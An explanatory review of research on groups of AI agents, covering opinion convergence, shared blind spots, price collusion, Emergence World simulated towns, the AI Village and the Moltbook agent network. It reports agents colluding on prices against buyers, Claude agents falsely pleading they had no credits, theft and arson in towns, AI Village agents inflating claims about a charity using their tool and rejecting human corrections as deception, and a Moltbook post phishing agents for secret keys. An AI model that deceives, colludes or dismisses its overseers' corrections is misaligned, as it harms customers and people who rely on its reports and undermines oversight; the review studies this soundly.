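When β = 2 and the bias h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses its preferred opinion 69% of the time, but only 4% of the time if everyone else holds the opposite opinion. A group that starts with most members against the preferred opinion can therefore stay that way, with about 94% of its members holding the opinion they don't prefer. At this value of β, a group can get stuck for any bias below about 0.27, and with a stronger bias it always moves to the preferred opinion.

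Groups running on Gemma 3 27B showed both outcomes. When agents started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on the first. When 90% started with the second, nearly all runs stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", they settled on renewable energy whatever the starting split. Based on measured values of β and h, groups are at risk of getting stuck on the opinion most agents start with for more than 60% of opinion pairs on Gemma, about 60% on a Gemini model and 30% on a GPT model.

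Temporary pressure can permanently change a group's opinion. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 that had settled on gender self-identification. The 50 switched to the opposing opinion and kept it after the 35 had left. For some opinion pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group could be enough.

These percentages are the share of pairs for which a group *can* get stuck, not how often groups do. The agents also had little chance to resist. The prompt told them to reply only with an opinion, nobody gave arguments, and the researchers turned off or minimized reasoning on the models that offered it.

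Agents can converge on a wrong answer even when they discuss the evidence. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the better one. After discussion, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with other Claude models. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right, so the groups that chose wrongly did so because they didn't share or use what their members knew.

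### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

All these groups needed interaction to reach agreement, but copies of one model can agree without it. A model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and two copies that see the same text assign the same probabilities. If one answer has a probability of 60%, 30 copies working separately will give it 18 times on average.

In a very similar case at Anthropic, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in another swarm to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.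 These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Duplicate mistakes are often harmful, unlike duplicate titles. Suppose five agents check a program and each has a 10% chance of missing a given flaw.

| How the agents' mistakes are related | Average number who miss the flaw | Chance that all five miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.001% |
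| Half of each agent's misses come from a blind spot they all share | 0.5 | 5% |
| Identical | 0.5 | 10% |

The agents make the same number of mistakes on average in every row. But when they share a blind spot, their mistakes tend to coincide, and all five agents miss the flaw about 5,000 times as often as independent agents would. If their mistakes are identical, the last four agents catch nothing that the first one misses.

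Timing can matter in the same way. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players are tempted to defect, or act selfishly, as in the public goods game. With typical payoffs, two cooperating players get 3 points each, a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing, and two defectors get 1 each. One defection lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5, while two at once lower it to 2. In Anthropic's repeated version of the game, the agents could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

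Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude, but still to be more alike than people are. Mixing models should reduce shared mistakes, but it also adds differences that a group can split along, as happened in the voting games with visible labels.

### When sellers' agents agree, buyers pay

In price collusion, the agents' agreement benefits the agents. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard model of price competition in which sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and had the goal of maximising its own profit. In theory, sellers in this position undercut each other until the price is barely above cost.

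With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Removing every direct channel didn't stop the agents, which could still see each other's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny. Such a board can have the same effect as a price agreement. A seller that cuts its price wins extra customers only until the others see the cut and match it. Each seller then has the same market share as before, but at a lower price. A seller that expects this has little reason to cut its price.

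Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under fierce competition. Collusion would keep the price further above cost, but Anthropic doesn't report that margin for the runs without a channel. The explicit price floors are therefore the clearer evidence.

High prices harm buyers in two ways. Suppose competition would bring the price down to 11, but the sellers hold it at 15. A hundred customers who buy anyway pay 400 more in total, all of which goes to the sellers. A customer willing to pay 13 buys nothing, although serving that customer would have cost only 10, and nobody gains from the lost sale.

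Unlike in the turf war, no agent here sabotages another, so the market looks healthy if judged by conflict among the agents. It also has no factions, since all the sellers cooperate. The only division is between the sellers and the buyers, who have no part in the agreement. The fault-line argument predicts harm to outsiders, but here a united group causes the harm.

### Unassigned roles and shared memory can be useful

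Agents that start out identical can diverge. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Nobody assigned them roles, but they specialised in different kinds of flaw, built their own tools and reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided which findings were new and valid, so the group had a central authority over results but not over the work.

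Anthropic compared this swarm with agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code. Both ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Swarm | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |

The swarm found almost 13 times as many flaws as the separate agents but used four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. That ratio is too favourable to the swarm, because about half of the flaws it found lay outside the core directories that the separate agents had to search. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

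The swarm's advantage may therefore come from its freedom to look where flaws were easy to find. Giving separate agents the same freedom would better test what coordination adds. The methods complemented each other, since they had only 12 flaws in common and the separate agents found nine that the much larger swarm missed. The task also suits a swarm, because one agent missing a flaw doesn't spoil another's work.

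Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave agents even less to work with. Groups of three, running on a mix of Claude, Kimi and Gemini models, could send messages and write to a shared text store. They began each of 100 cycles with no memory of the previous one. The prompt told them to "Explore and play!" and gave the cycle number. Text in the store decayed. Letters and numbers became garbled after a few cycles, and the software deleted whole entries after about 16. Agents could keep an idea longer only by reading it and writing it out again.

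In all ten runs, the agents kept ideas alive in this way. Some invented names stayed in use for almost the whole run. The groups managed the store differently, however:

- In four runs, they kept adding to a few long entries, although the older parts were often unreadable.
- In another four, they wrote a set of notes in each cycle for the next one to read.
- In two, they put much of the content into the titles of entries, which didn't decay. One of these groups created 1,690 different titles.

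Nobody had designed these methods, and they solved a problem for agents without a memory. Some of the similarity between runs probably came from the prompt. Every group began to put cycle numbers in its titles, most likely because the prompt included one. Jones and Hauert didn't run a version without decay, so their experiment can't show that decay caused the agents to organise. The agents also had no task beyond playing, so there was no result to show which method worked best.

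## What happens when agents are left running for days or weeks?

Ten AI agents left to run a simulated town for two weeks may build an orderly government, commit hundreds of crimes or all die, and much depends on which model they run on. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports all three outcomes in towns that started out the same. Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than a day, which gave agents little time to hold grudges, rewrite their own laws or run out of supplies.

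### From Smallville to Emergence World

In 2023, researchers at Stanford created Smallville, a simulated town whose LLM agents stored memories, rated their importance and periodically drew conclusions from them. The agents behaved in believably human ways for up to a week of simulated time. In 2024, the company Altera ran Project Sid, which put up to about 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft. The agents took on specialised roles and spread a religion, but the experiment lasted only four hours of real time. Each project used a single company's models, so neither could show how much the choice of model mattered.

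The company Emergence AI built Emergence World to run for longer and to compare models. Its town has more than 40 places, New York's weather and time, live news and internet access. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four models. All five towns had the same names, roles, rules and starting conditions.

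The agents have over 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places. For example, an agent must go to the town hall to vote. They keep a record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships. Their energy falls constantly, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. It can also ask for credits as a gift, or steal up to ten at a time.

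No agent has authority over the rest. Any of them can make a proposal, which passes if 70% of all agents support it. A background program then carries out the decision, which may change the constitution, add a tool or permanently remove an agent.

Every agent had the same rules against violence, theft and arson, but nobody enforced them. Agents could report a crime at the town's police station, but *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) points out that a report had no effect. The designers wanted to see whether agents would follow the rules anyway.

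### Five towns, five outcomes

The crime figures for the single-model towns come from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The two figures for the mixed town come from the paper and the post.

| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini | 683, still rising | 10 | Regular votes with some dissent |
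| Grok | 183 | 0, all dead within four days | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, all dead within seven days | Proposals but no votes |
| Mixed | 237 or 352 | 3 | The most votes, with the least agreement |

Violence does not seem to explain why the Grok town collapsed. The Gemini town had far more crime and no deaths, and every agent died in the GPT-5-mini town, which had almost no crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied the released logs and concluded that the agents appear to have died from lack of energy, not from crime. Some still had credits when they died, so they could have paid to recharge.

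Fighting and neglect are therefore separate failures. Kozobarich describes similar neglect in TerraLingua, another simulated world. When researchers encouraged the agents there to be more creative, the agents wrote more but spent less effort gathering resources, and their society became less stable.

The Claude town was the most orderly, but its 98% approval rate should be read with care. A proposal passed automatically once seven of the ten agents supported it, including the proposer, so six more votes were enough. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal, which suggests that voting often closed before the last few agents had taken a position. Even so, very few of the votes cast were against, which Emergence AI compares to rubber-stamping.

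An active government isn't necessarily useful, either. The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction, and added 32 articles to their constitution in all. Kozobarich reports that in an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, agents expanded a 200-word constitution to nearly 10,000 words and spent more time debating procedure than making policy. Akkil and colleagues count the Claude town's new articles but don't measure whether the agents obeyed them.

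None of the five towns had central control, yet one had no crime and another had 683 crimes, so the lack of central control can't explain the difference. It might still have made some of the towns worse, but there was no town with a coordinator to compare them with.

The experiment also provides little evidence about factions. Agents could label each other as allies or rivals, and Akkil and colleagues report the number and variety of labels the agents used. They don't report whether alliances in the mixed town followed model families, as they would if the fault-line argument were right.

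### The town without crime had the most proven lies

Fortune (2026) called the Claude town the most socially stable, which its crime and survival figures support, but it was not the most honest. Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions from the five towns and flag possible deception. They then checked each flag against the records of credits, votes and actions.

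| Town | Confirmed deceptions | Impossible to check | False alarms | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Mixed | 12 | 9 | 7 | 28 |
| Gemini | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every confirmed case in the Claude town, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, while the ledger showed that it still had some. The remaining 11 flags concerned two declared experiments, in which agents spread false claims to see how the others would respond. Akkil and colleagues set these aside because the town's rules encouraged such tests.

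The raw count overstates how badly the Claude agents behaved. One false plea sent to five agents counts as five deceptions, and all 29 flags came from about six episodes. The Claude town also had ten living agents for the full 15 days, so its 18 deceptions come to 0.12 per agent per day. The Grok town's four deceptions, over at most four days, come to at least 0.10 per agent per day. These figures show that a crime count can miss a lot of bad behaviour, but not that Claude agents lied more readily than Grok agents.

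The timing is more worrying, because the classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town until the tenth day. A one-week test would have found neither crime nor deception there. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the first week may be enough to predict how a town turns out. It may predict whether a town collapses, but it gave no sign of the later deception in the Claude town, which had looked safest.

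The classifier's false alarms also matter for anyone who uses one model to monitor others. It sometimes marked a true accusation as a lie, as when a Gemini agent correctly complained that another agent had stolen credits and set a fire. Automatically penalising every flagged agent would punish some for reporting crimes.

Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times, but the records confirmed only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes across all five towns. In one of the two trades, the recipient publicly rejected the payment and returned it.

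### Do bad neighbours corrupt good agents?

The claim that peaceful agents turn bad in bad company attracted the most attention, but Akkil and colleagues' figures for the mixed town give it little support. Emergence AI says in its post that Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed one, and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Akkil and colleagues call this *normative drift*.

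| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Violations there | Share of actions there | Share of actions in its own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok | 3 | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude | 2 | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions. Kade committed all three on day 10, threatening a Gemini agent called Flora once and stealing from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, spent part of its time publishing statistical analyses that built on Kade's work and putting up a monument to agents that had died.

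This looks more like retaliation than picking up bad habits. Kade didn't start setting fires, and it stole only from the agent that had wronged it. Its clean record in the Claude town doesn't show how it would have reacted to the same provocation there, because nobody in that town burned its home down. Adding a scripted arsonist to an all-Claude town would separate the effect of provocation from the effect of living among other models.

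The evidence that peers *restrain* agents is stronger. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to a "low-violation majority" around them. (Elsewhere in the same discussion, they describe the Claude agents as living among a "high-violation majority". The first description fits better, since Flora and Mira, another Gemini agent, committed 216 of the 237 violations.)

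However, roles could explain part of the drop. In the mixed town, Grok ran only the scientist, the designer of new capabilities and the intelligence gatherer. Anchor and Flora, which joined in the first day's fights in the Grok town, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. The three Grok agents in the mixed town therefore differed from the ten in the Grok town in their roles as well as their neighbours. Nine of the ten Grok violations in the mixed town came from Blackbox, the intelligence gatherer, whose role description includes "Take what you can". A fairer comparison would look at the same three roles in both towns.

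Mixing models didn't help the agents survive. When each model had its own town, all the Claude and Gemini agents survived and all the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents died. If the agents in the mixed town had fared the same way, five would have survived, but only three did. At least one of the losses was a political decision, in which an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

### The crime count for the mixed town is uncertain

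The paper's total of 237 consists of 158 acts of violence, 24 thefts and 55 fires. The company's post gives 352, and Desmarais repeats that figure in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*. Neither the paper nor the post explains the difference, which could come from a different run or a different way of counting. The paper is also inconsistent about how many fires Flora set, giving 56 in one place and 28 in another.

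Whether peers seem to restrain each other depends on which total is used for the mixed town, 237 or 352 violations. If each agent there had broken the rules as often as its model did at home, the town would have had about 385 violations, based on the paper's rates. The lower total is 38% below that, but the higher one is only 9% below.

The home rates may be too high. Two crimes at a rate of 0.4% would mean that the ten GPT-5-mini agents took only about 500 actions in total before they died. The AI classifier counted 23 violations in that town because it included failed attempts and mere mentions of crimes, and 23 violations at 0.4% would mean a more plausible 5,750 actions. The home rates may therefore come from the classifier's looser count, while the rates for the mixed town come from completed acts.

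If so, the home rates for completed crimes would be about 2.0% for Grok and 3.6% for Gemini. Grok agents would still have behaved much better in the mixed town, but Gemini agents would have behaved slightly worse. The mixed town's expected total would be about 230 crimes, close to the paper's 237, so mixing would have had no overall effect on crime.

Crime in the mixed town levelled off towards the end, and Akkil and colleagues mention growing restraint as a possible reason. In its post, the company gives the simpler explanation that seven of the agents were dead by then.

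### How much of the behaviour did the designers write in?

The designers, rather than the agents, introduced crime by providing tools for punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, though it added that violence was criminal. Some role descriptions also encouraged conflict. Flora's suggested using resources to "destabilize rivals". Anchor's title was conflict mediator, but its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", with "physical confrontations" among the suggested means.

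van Duijn and colleagues warn that agents may act antisocially simply by playing an assigned part too well. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found evidence for this when they rebuilt the town on a smaller scale, with the same ten profiles, a newer Grok model and runs of two or three simulated days. Anchor alone committed 90% of all crimes in one set of runs and 86% in another. Hyland-Wood and colleagues don't consider this a failure of the model, because the crimes were moves in a game.

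Akkil and colleagues reasonably reply that they included the crime tools to create moral dilemmas, and that whether agents use them is part of what the experiment measures. Since every town had the same tools and roles, these alone can't explain why the towns differed. In the Claude town, Anchor committed no crimes and proposed requiring all public research claims to be testable. Even in the mixed town, where it ran on Gemini, it committed only three violations.

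The reply works for comparisons between models, but not for the overall amount of crime. A company can't use the Gemini town's 683 crimes to predict how often its agents will do harm in a job where they have no arson tool. The crimes show what a model did when its prompt both forbade an action and hinted at it. That is still useful to know, since people also write contradictory instructions by accident.

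Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers also attribute the crimes to the length of the experiment, which gave the agents ample time to develop distinct personalities. This fits the Gemini town, where the classifier flagged 14 violations on the first day and 124 on the last, but not the Grok town. There, Blackbox and Anchor were punching each other within hours of the start, Flora was stealing soon afterwards, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

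The published figures also describe only one run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and say the broad outcome was consistent, although the numbers varied. In the rebuilt town, five runs with identical rules had 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes. These runs were shorter and used different software, so the original town's results may vary less. Still, a difference between two towns means little without knowing how much runs of the same town differ.

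The towns ran on cheap, fast models because running ten agents continuously for 15 days is expensive. The models' makers have since released newer ones, and the Grok model is no longer available. Akkil and colleagues present the study as an illustration of what long runs can reveal, not as a ranking of models, and use it to argue for runtime gates on dangerous actions.

### Bad information can be enough

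Emergence AI published a second season in September 2026. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli (2026) describes expressions that agents in these towns invented and spread without being told to. Agents in one town called reviewers from outside a project "cold hands". Agents in another warned each other that "the ledger remembers", meaning that earlier misdeeds would be held against them. The agents soon used these phrases without explaining them, which makes their conversations harder for people to follow.

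This time, the researchers also exposed the agents to phishing attacks and false information. 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language report *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类* describes one scenario in which agents accepted false claims from others without checking them and voted to "kill" another agent. A group that decides by vote can therefore do serious harm without much hostility if its members trust each other's claims too easily.

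### Real tools and a shared goal

Similar problems have appeared in the AI Village, which has run for more than a year with agents that aren't playing townspeople. It began with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 running for eight. They work towards each goal for one to three weeks, using real email accounts, documents and websites. In their first season they raised $2,000 for charity, according to *The AI Village*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

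| | Emergence World | AI Village |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Each agent pursues its own role and has to survive | Usually a shared goal, such as raising money |
| Effects of actions | Mostly inside the simulation | Emails and websites that reach real people |
| Supervision | Nobody enforces the rules | Organisers watch and sometimes step in |
| Typical failures | Violence, neglect, false pleas for credits | Lost context, false consensus, inflated claims |

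Many of the Village's failures start with memory. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent condenses it. Kozobarich observes that agents are more likely to keep their conclusions through this process than the doubts attached to them. An agent's notes can end up presenting a guess as a fact, and other agents may then build on it.

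In a project to reduce global poverty, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as evidence that their tool was useful and routinely cited it in their emails. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. An agent in the Claude town could tell from its own balance that its plea was false, but this claim became false by stages, and the people who received the emails had no easy way to know.

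Agents can make such errors worse by agreeing with each other. When the agents could ask humans to carry out tasks in the physical world, one suggested a scavenger hunt. Encouraged by each other's praise, they expanded the plan within five minutes to include time capsules around the world, a network of environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made some sense given the previous one, but the project failed because it had grown too large.

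Suspicion spread just as easily. In one game, the agents built software together while each secretly rolled a die every day to find out whether it was a saboteur. Saboteurs had to hide a reference to an egg in the code. One agent mistook untidy spacing in GPT-5's code for a hidden message about eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out. Knowing that anyone might be a saboteur was enough to turn the agents against one of their own, even without an existing division in the group.

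Human supervision didn't always correct these mistakes. The group also voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical fault. The next day, an organiser explained that the fault had been real, but the agents let their decision stand, and one of them said that Claude Code had "falsely" blamed the platform. Another time, the agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When humans told them it didn't exist, the agents took the correction as an attempt to deceive them. One agent later wrote in the Village's history that they had chosen to trust their shared experience over the official account.

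The Village is not a controlled experiment, and Kozobarich's examples don't show how often such things happen. They do show that being able to correct agents is different from being able to stop them. The organisers can pause the whole Village whatever the agents think, but they can correct agents with an explanation only if the agents believe it.

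## What have agents done on open platforms with few rules?

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agents wrote millions of posts but rarely held conversations. No one has shown that the stories that alarmed the public came from agents acting unprompted. The agents did cause some trouble themselves, mostly by giving away secrets. Unlike Emergence World or the AI Village, Moltbook mixed agents set up by thousands of different owners.

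### How Moltbook worked

Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Members post in topic communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. The rules allowed only AI agents to take part, while humans could watch.

Most agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an LLM agent running on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joined Moltbook. The owner installed Moltbook's instruction file, the agent registered itself, and the owner confirmed this by email and with a post on X. After that, a timer called the heartbeat prompted the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it, every few hours at first and every 30 minutes from 5 February. Each time, the agent would read the feed and might comment or post.

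No agent directed the others, but Moltbook's operators could change what all of them did by editing the checklist. Owners wrote their agents' personalities and could tell an agent to post something at any time.

The boom was short. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers activity on the site until 6 October 2026. The number of weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. At the end of that period, the site still received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active each day. Of more than 1.5 million registered agents, about 185,000 ever posted or commented.

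### A crowd with little conversation

De Marzo and colleagues studied more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found many patterns familiar from human sites. A few posts attracted huge discussions while most got little attention, and the growth of a discussion slowed roughly in proportion to the post's age, as on Twitter.

Upvotes grew more slowly with discussion size than they do on Reddit. A discussion with ten times as many comments got about six times as many upvotes on average (a power law with exponent 0.79), while on Reddit it would get about ten times as many. The difference remained after checks on downvotes, the author's popularity and the age of the post, and its cause is unknown.

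These similarities don't show that agents socialise as people do, because attention becomes uneven whenever readers favour what is already popular. The figures also leave out 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded, and with them about half of all the comments collected.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used data from the first 40 days to study whether agents engaged with each other. They found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Only 3.3% of links between a commenter and an author ran in both directions, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. About 65% of the comments they classified had no argumentative connection to the post, and open disagreement was almost absent.

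These conditions don't favour factions. Influence and attention were very uneven, as the first premise of the fault-line argument predicts, but a faction needs members who keep favouring each other, and most agents rarely met the same agent twice. Agents didn't sort themselves by interest either. Almost 98% never posted in a community that matched their own profile, and the travel community contained nothing about travel. The software may explain much of this, since the agents' checklist didn't include looking for replies to their own posts until March.

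### Norms, rewards and the checklist

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 148,000 agents over the first month and found more order. An LLM judge recognised at least one recurring type of post as a community norm in 130 of the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts. However, similar posts aren't necessarily conventions like those in the naming game, because agents may all have copied a template or followed the same instructions.

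A flood of spam on 9 February provides a better test. Agents published 356,389 posts that day in a machine-readable format for creating digital tokens, 96% of all posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 different posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to tokens, 305 of them complaints. Some complaints came from communities the spam had never reached.

Moltbook's agents could recognise a nuisance and object to it, but they did little to stop it. Voting didn't help, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found a downvote on only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments. The successful commons Ostrom studied had monitors and graduated penalties, which Moltbook's agents lacked.

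Agents also seemed to respond to approval. Feng and colleagues report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post, and that these later posts had less to do with their stated personality. This comparison can't show that upvotes caused the change. An agent whose most upvoted post came early, when there was less competition for attention, would have made most of its posts afterward even if upvotes had no effect.

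Changes to Moltbook's instructions had clearer effects, though not always the claimed ones. After the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. But they still averaged 3.6 posts, above the stated limit of three, so the limit can't have been strictly enforced.

On 14 February, the instructions banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main community, and such posts fell by 83% there. Zerhoudi and colleagues count this as a success for hard constraints, but their percentages imply that all other posts there fell by about 79% over the same period, so most of the drop wasn't specific to cryptocurrency posts. The share of cryptocurrency posts later fell to 15%, then rebounded to 53% after further changes to the site.

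### How much of the content was harmful?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, classified 44,376 of the 44,411 posts they collected from before 1 February. They labelled 73% safe, 8.4% "edgy" (provocative but harmless), 10.4% toxic (such as insults or hate speech), 6.7% manipulative and 1.4% malicious (such as scams). One malicious post posed as a system alert and told agents to reply with their secret keys or be disconnected.

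Risk varied by topic. Among technical posts, 93% were safe, compared with 40% of political posts. Posts about economics had the highest share of malicious content, at 6.3%.

Harmful posts were also more common in busy hours. Hours with ten posts or fewer contained almost none, while in hours with 1,000 to 5,000 posts, an average of about 10% were harmful. In the busiest hour, on the afternoon of 31 January, the share of toxic, manipulative or malicious posts reached 67%. Jiang and colleagues compare this to people losing their individual judgement in a crowd.

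A single account may explain much of the toxic content. An agent called Hackerclaw posted 4,535 nearly identical messages, often less than ten seconds apart, with slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans". The busiest hour contained 3,987 of the 4,634 toxic posts in the dataset. Outside that hour, 1.8% of posts were toxic. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many of Hackerclaw's messages fell in that hour, but if most did, the surge came largely from this one account.

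Zerhoudi and colleagues later labelled 2.5 million posts and comments and put 27.6% in the three harmful classes. Ten accounts out of 30,528 produced a fifth of the harmful content. Other agents gave these ten accounts 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

The concentration is striking, but the overall level is doubtful. The larger study gave each item the label of the most similar group of posts already labelled in the earlier study, but the two studies' results differ sharply.

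| Topic | Safe, according to Jiang and colleagues | Safe, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 93% | 67% |
| Socialising | 72% | 68% |
| Abstract viewpoints | 50% | 10% |
| Politics | 40% | 0.2% |

A method that finds almost no safe political content is probably measuring the subject as well as the harm. Moltbook may also have become worse, and the later study includes comments as well as posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues also say two human experts made the original labels, but humans labelled only 381 of those posts and an LLM labelled the rest. If one account's slogans dominated the toxic examples, they could have skewed the later labels too.

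The tone of the site was mostly mild. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) analysed 232,000 posts from the first 12 days and rated two-thirds of them neutral. Anger was the main emotion in 63 posts. These results are consistent with the toxicity figures, because a slogan about getting rid of humans can be hostile without sounding angry.

Brach and colleagues also tested whether training on Moltbook posts could harm future models. After they trained a model on the posts, its score on a truthfulness test fell from 37% to as low as 19%. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to about 21%, so there was little sign that text from agents was more harmful than ordinary forum text.

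### Who wrote the alarming posts?

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about lobsters and declared humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of agents' posts to test whether they had written these ones unprompted.

An agent following its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation,

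CoV = σ / μ,

where μ is the average time between an agent's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those times. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.16.

Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% were classed as autonomous, 55% as human-influenced, and 30% fell in between.

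Li then looked for the first agent to post on each of six famous themes. The site had gone offline after a security breach, and owners had to reconnect their agents when it returned, so Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the outage.

| Theme | Timing of the first agent | Fall in share of content after the restart | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-driven |
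| The lobster religion, "Crustafarianism" | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-driven |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-driven |
| Hostility to humanity | In between | 7.2-fold | Human-driven |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook's instructions |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". This conclusion is stronger than the timing evidence supports, because an agent can also post irregularly without anyone prompting it.

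An unprompted agent can post at irregular intervals because it doesn't have to post at every scheduled check, or heartbeat. If it posts after a random share p of its checks, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the time between its posts is √(1 − p). At p = 0.3, the CoV is 0.84, which puts the agent in the middle group. To count as autonomous, it must post after more than three-quarters of its checks. The first agent to post hostility to humanity had a CoV of 0.88, which would fit an unprompted agent that posts after about 22% of its checks.

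The shutdown and the change of schedule can also distort the CoV. Suppose an agent posts every four hours except for one gap of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown. With 20 normal gaps, its CoV is 1.44, so it would count as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out the long gap. Moltbook also shortened the heartbeat from hours to 30 minutes during the study, which would make an agent that followed the schedule look irregular.

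Li treats the restart after the shutdown as the main confirmation of the method, because 88% of agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. But the same paper also gives the opposite explanation, that autonomous agents resumed before human operators returned. Every owner had to reconnect their agent, so an early return may only show that the owner was paying attention. The paper also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but its stated start and end times are almost 68 hours apart.

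Other clues don't settle the matter. In an earlier version of the study, Li found that irregular agents were more likely to have owners with no followers on X and to write promotional posts. Both associations disappeared with more data and a higher minimum number of posts. The fall in themes after the restart isn't specific to human prompting either. Talk of "my human", which the instructions encouraged, fell further than three of the four themes that Li attributes to people.

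However, separate evidence suggests that humans were involved. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist. Brach and colleagues review earlier work which found that activity also peaked during North American and European business hours. De Marzo and colleagues reasonably reply that people can't have controlled millions of individual interactions, but one post written by a person can be enough to start a story.

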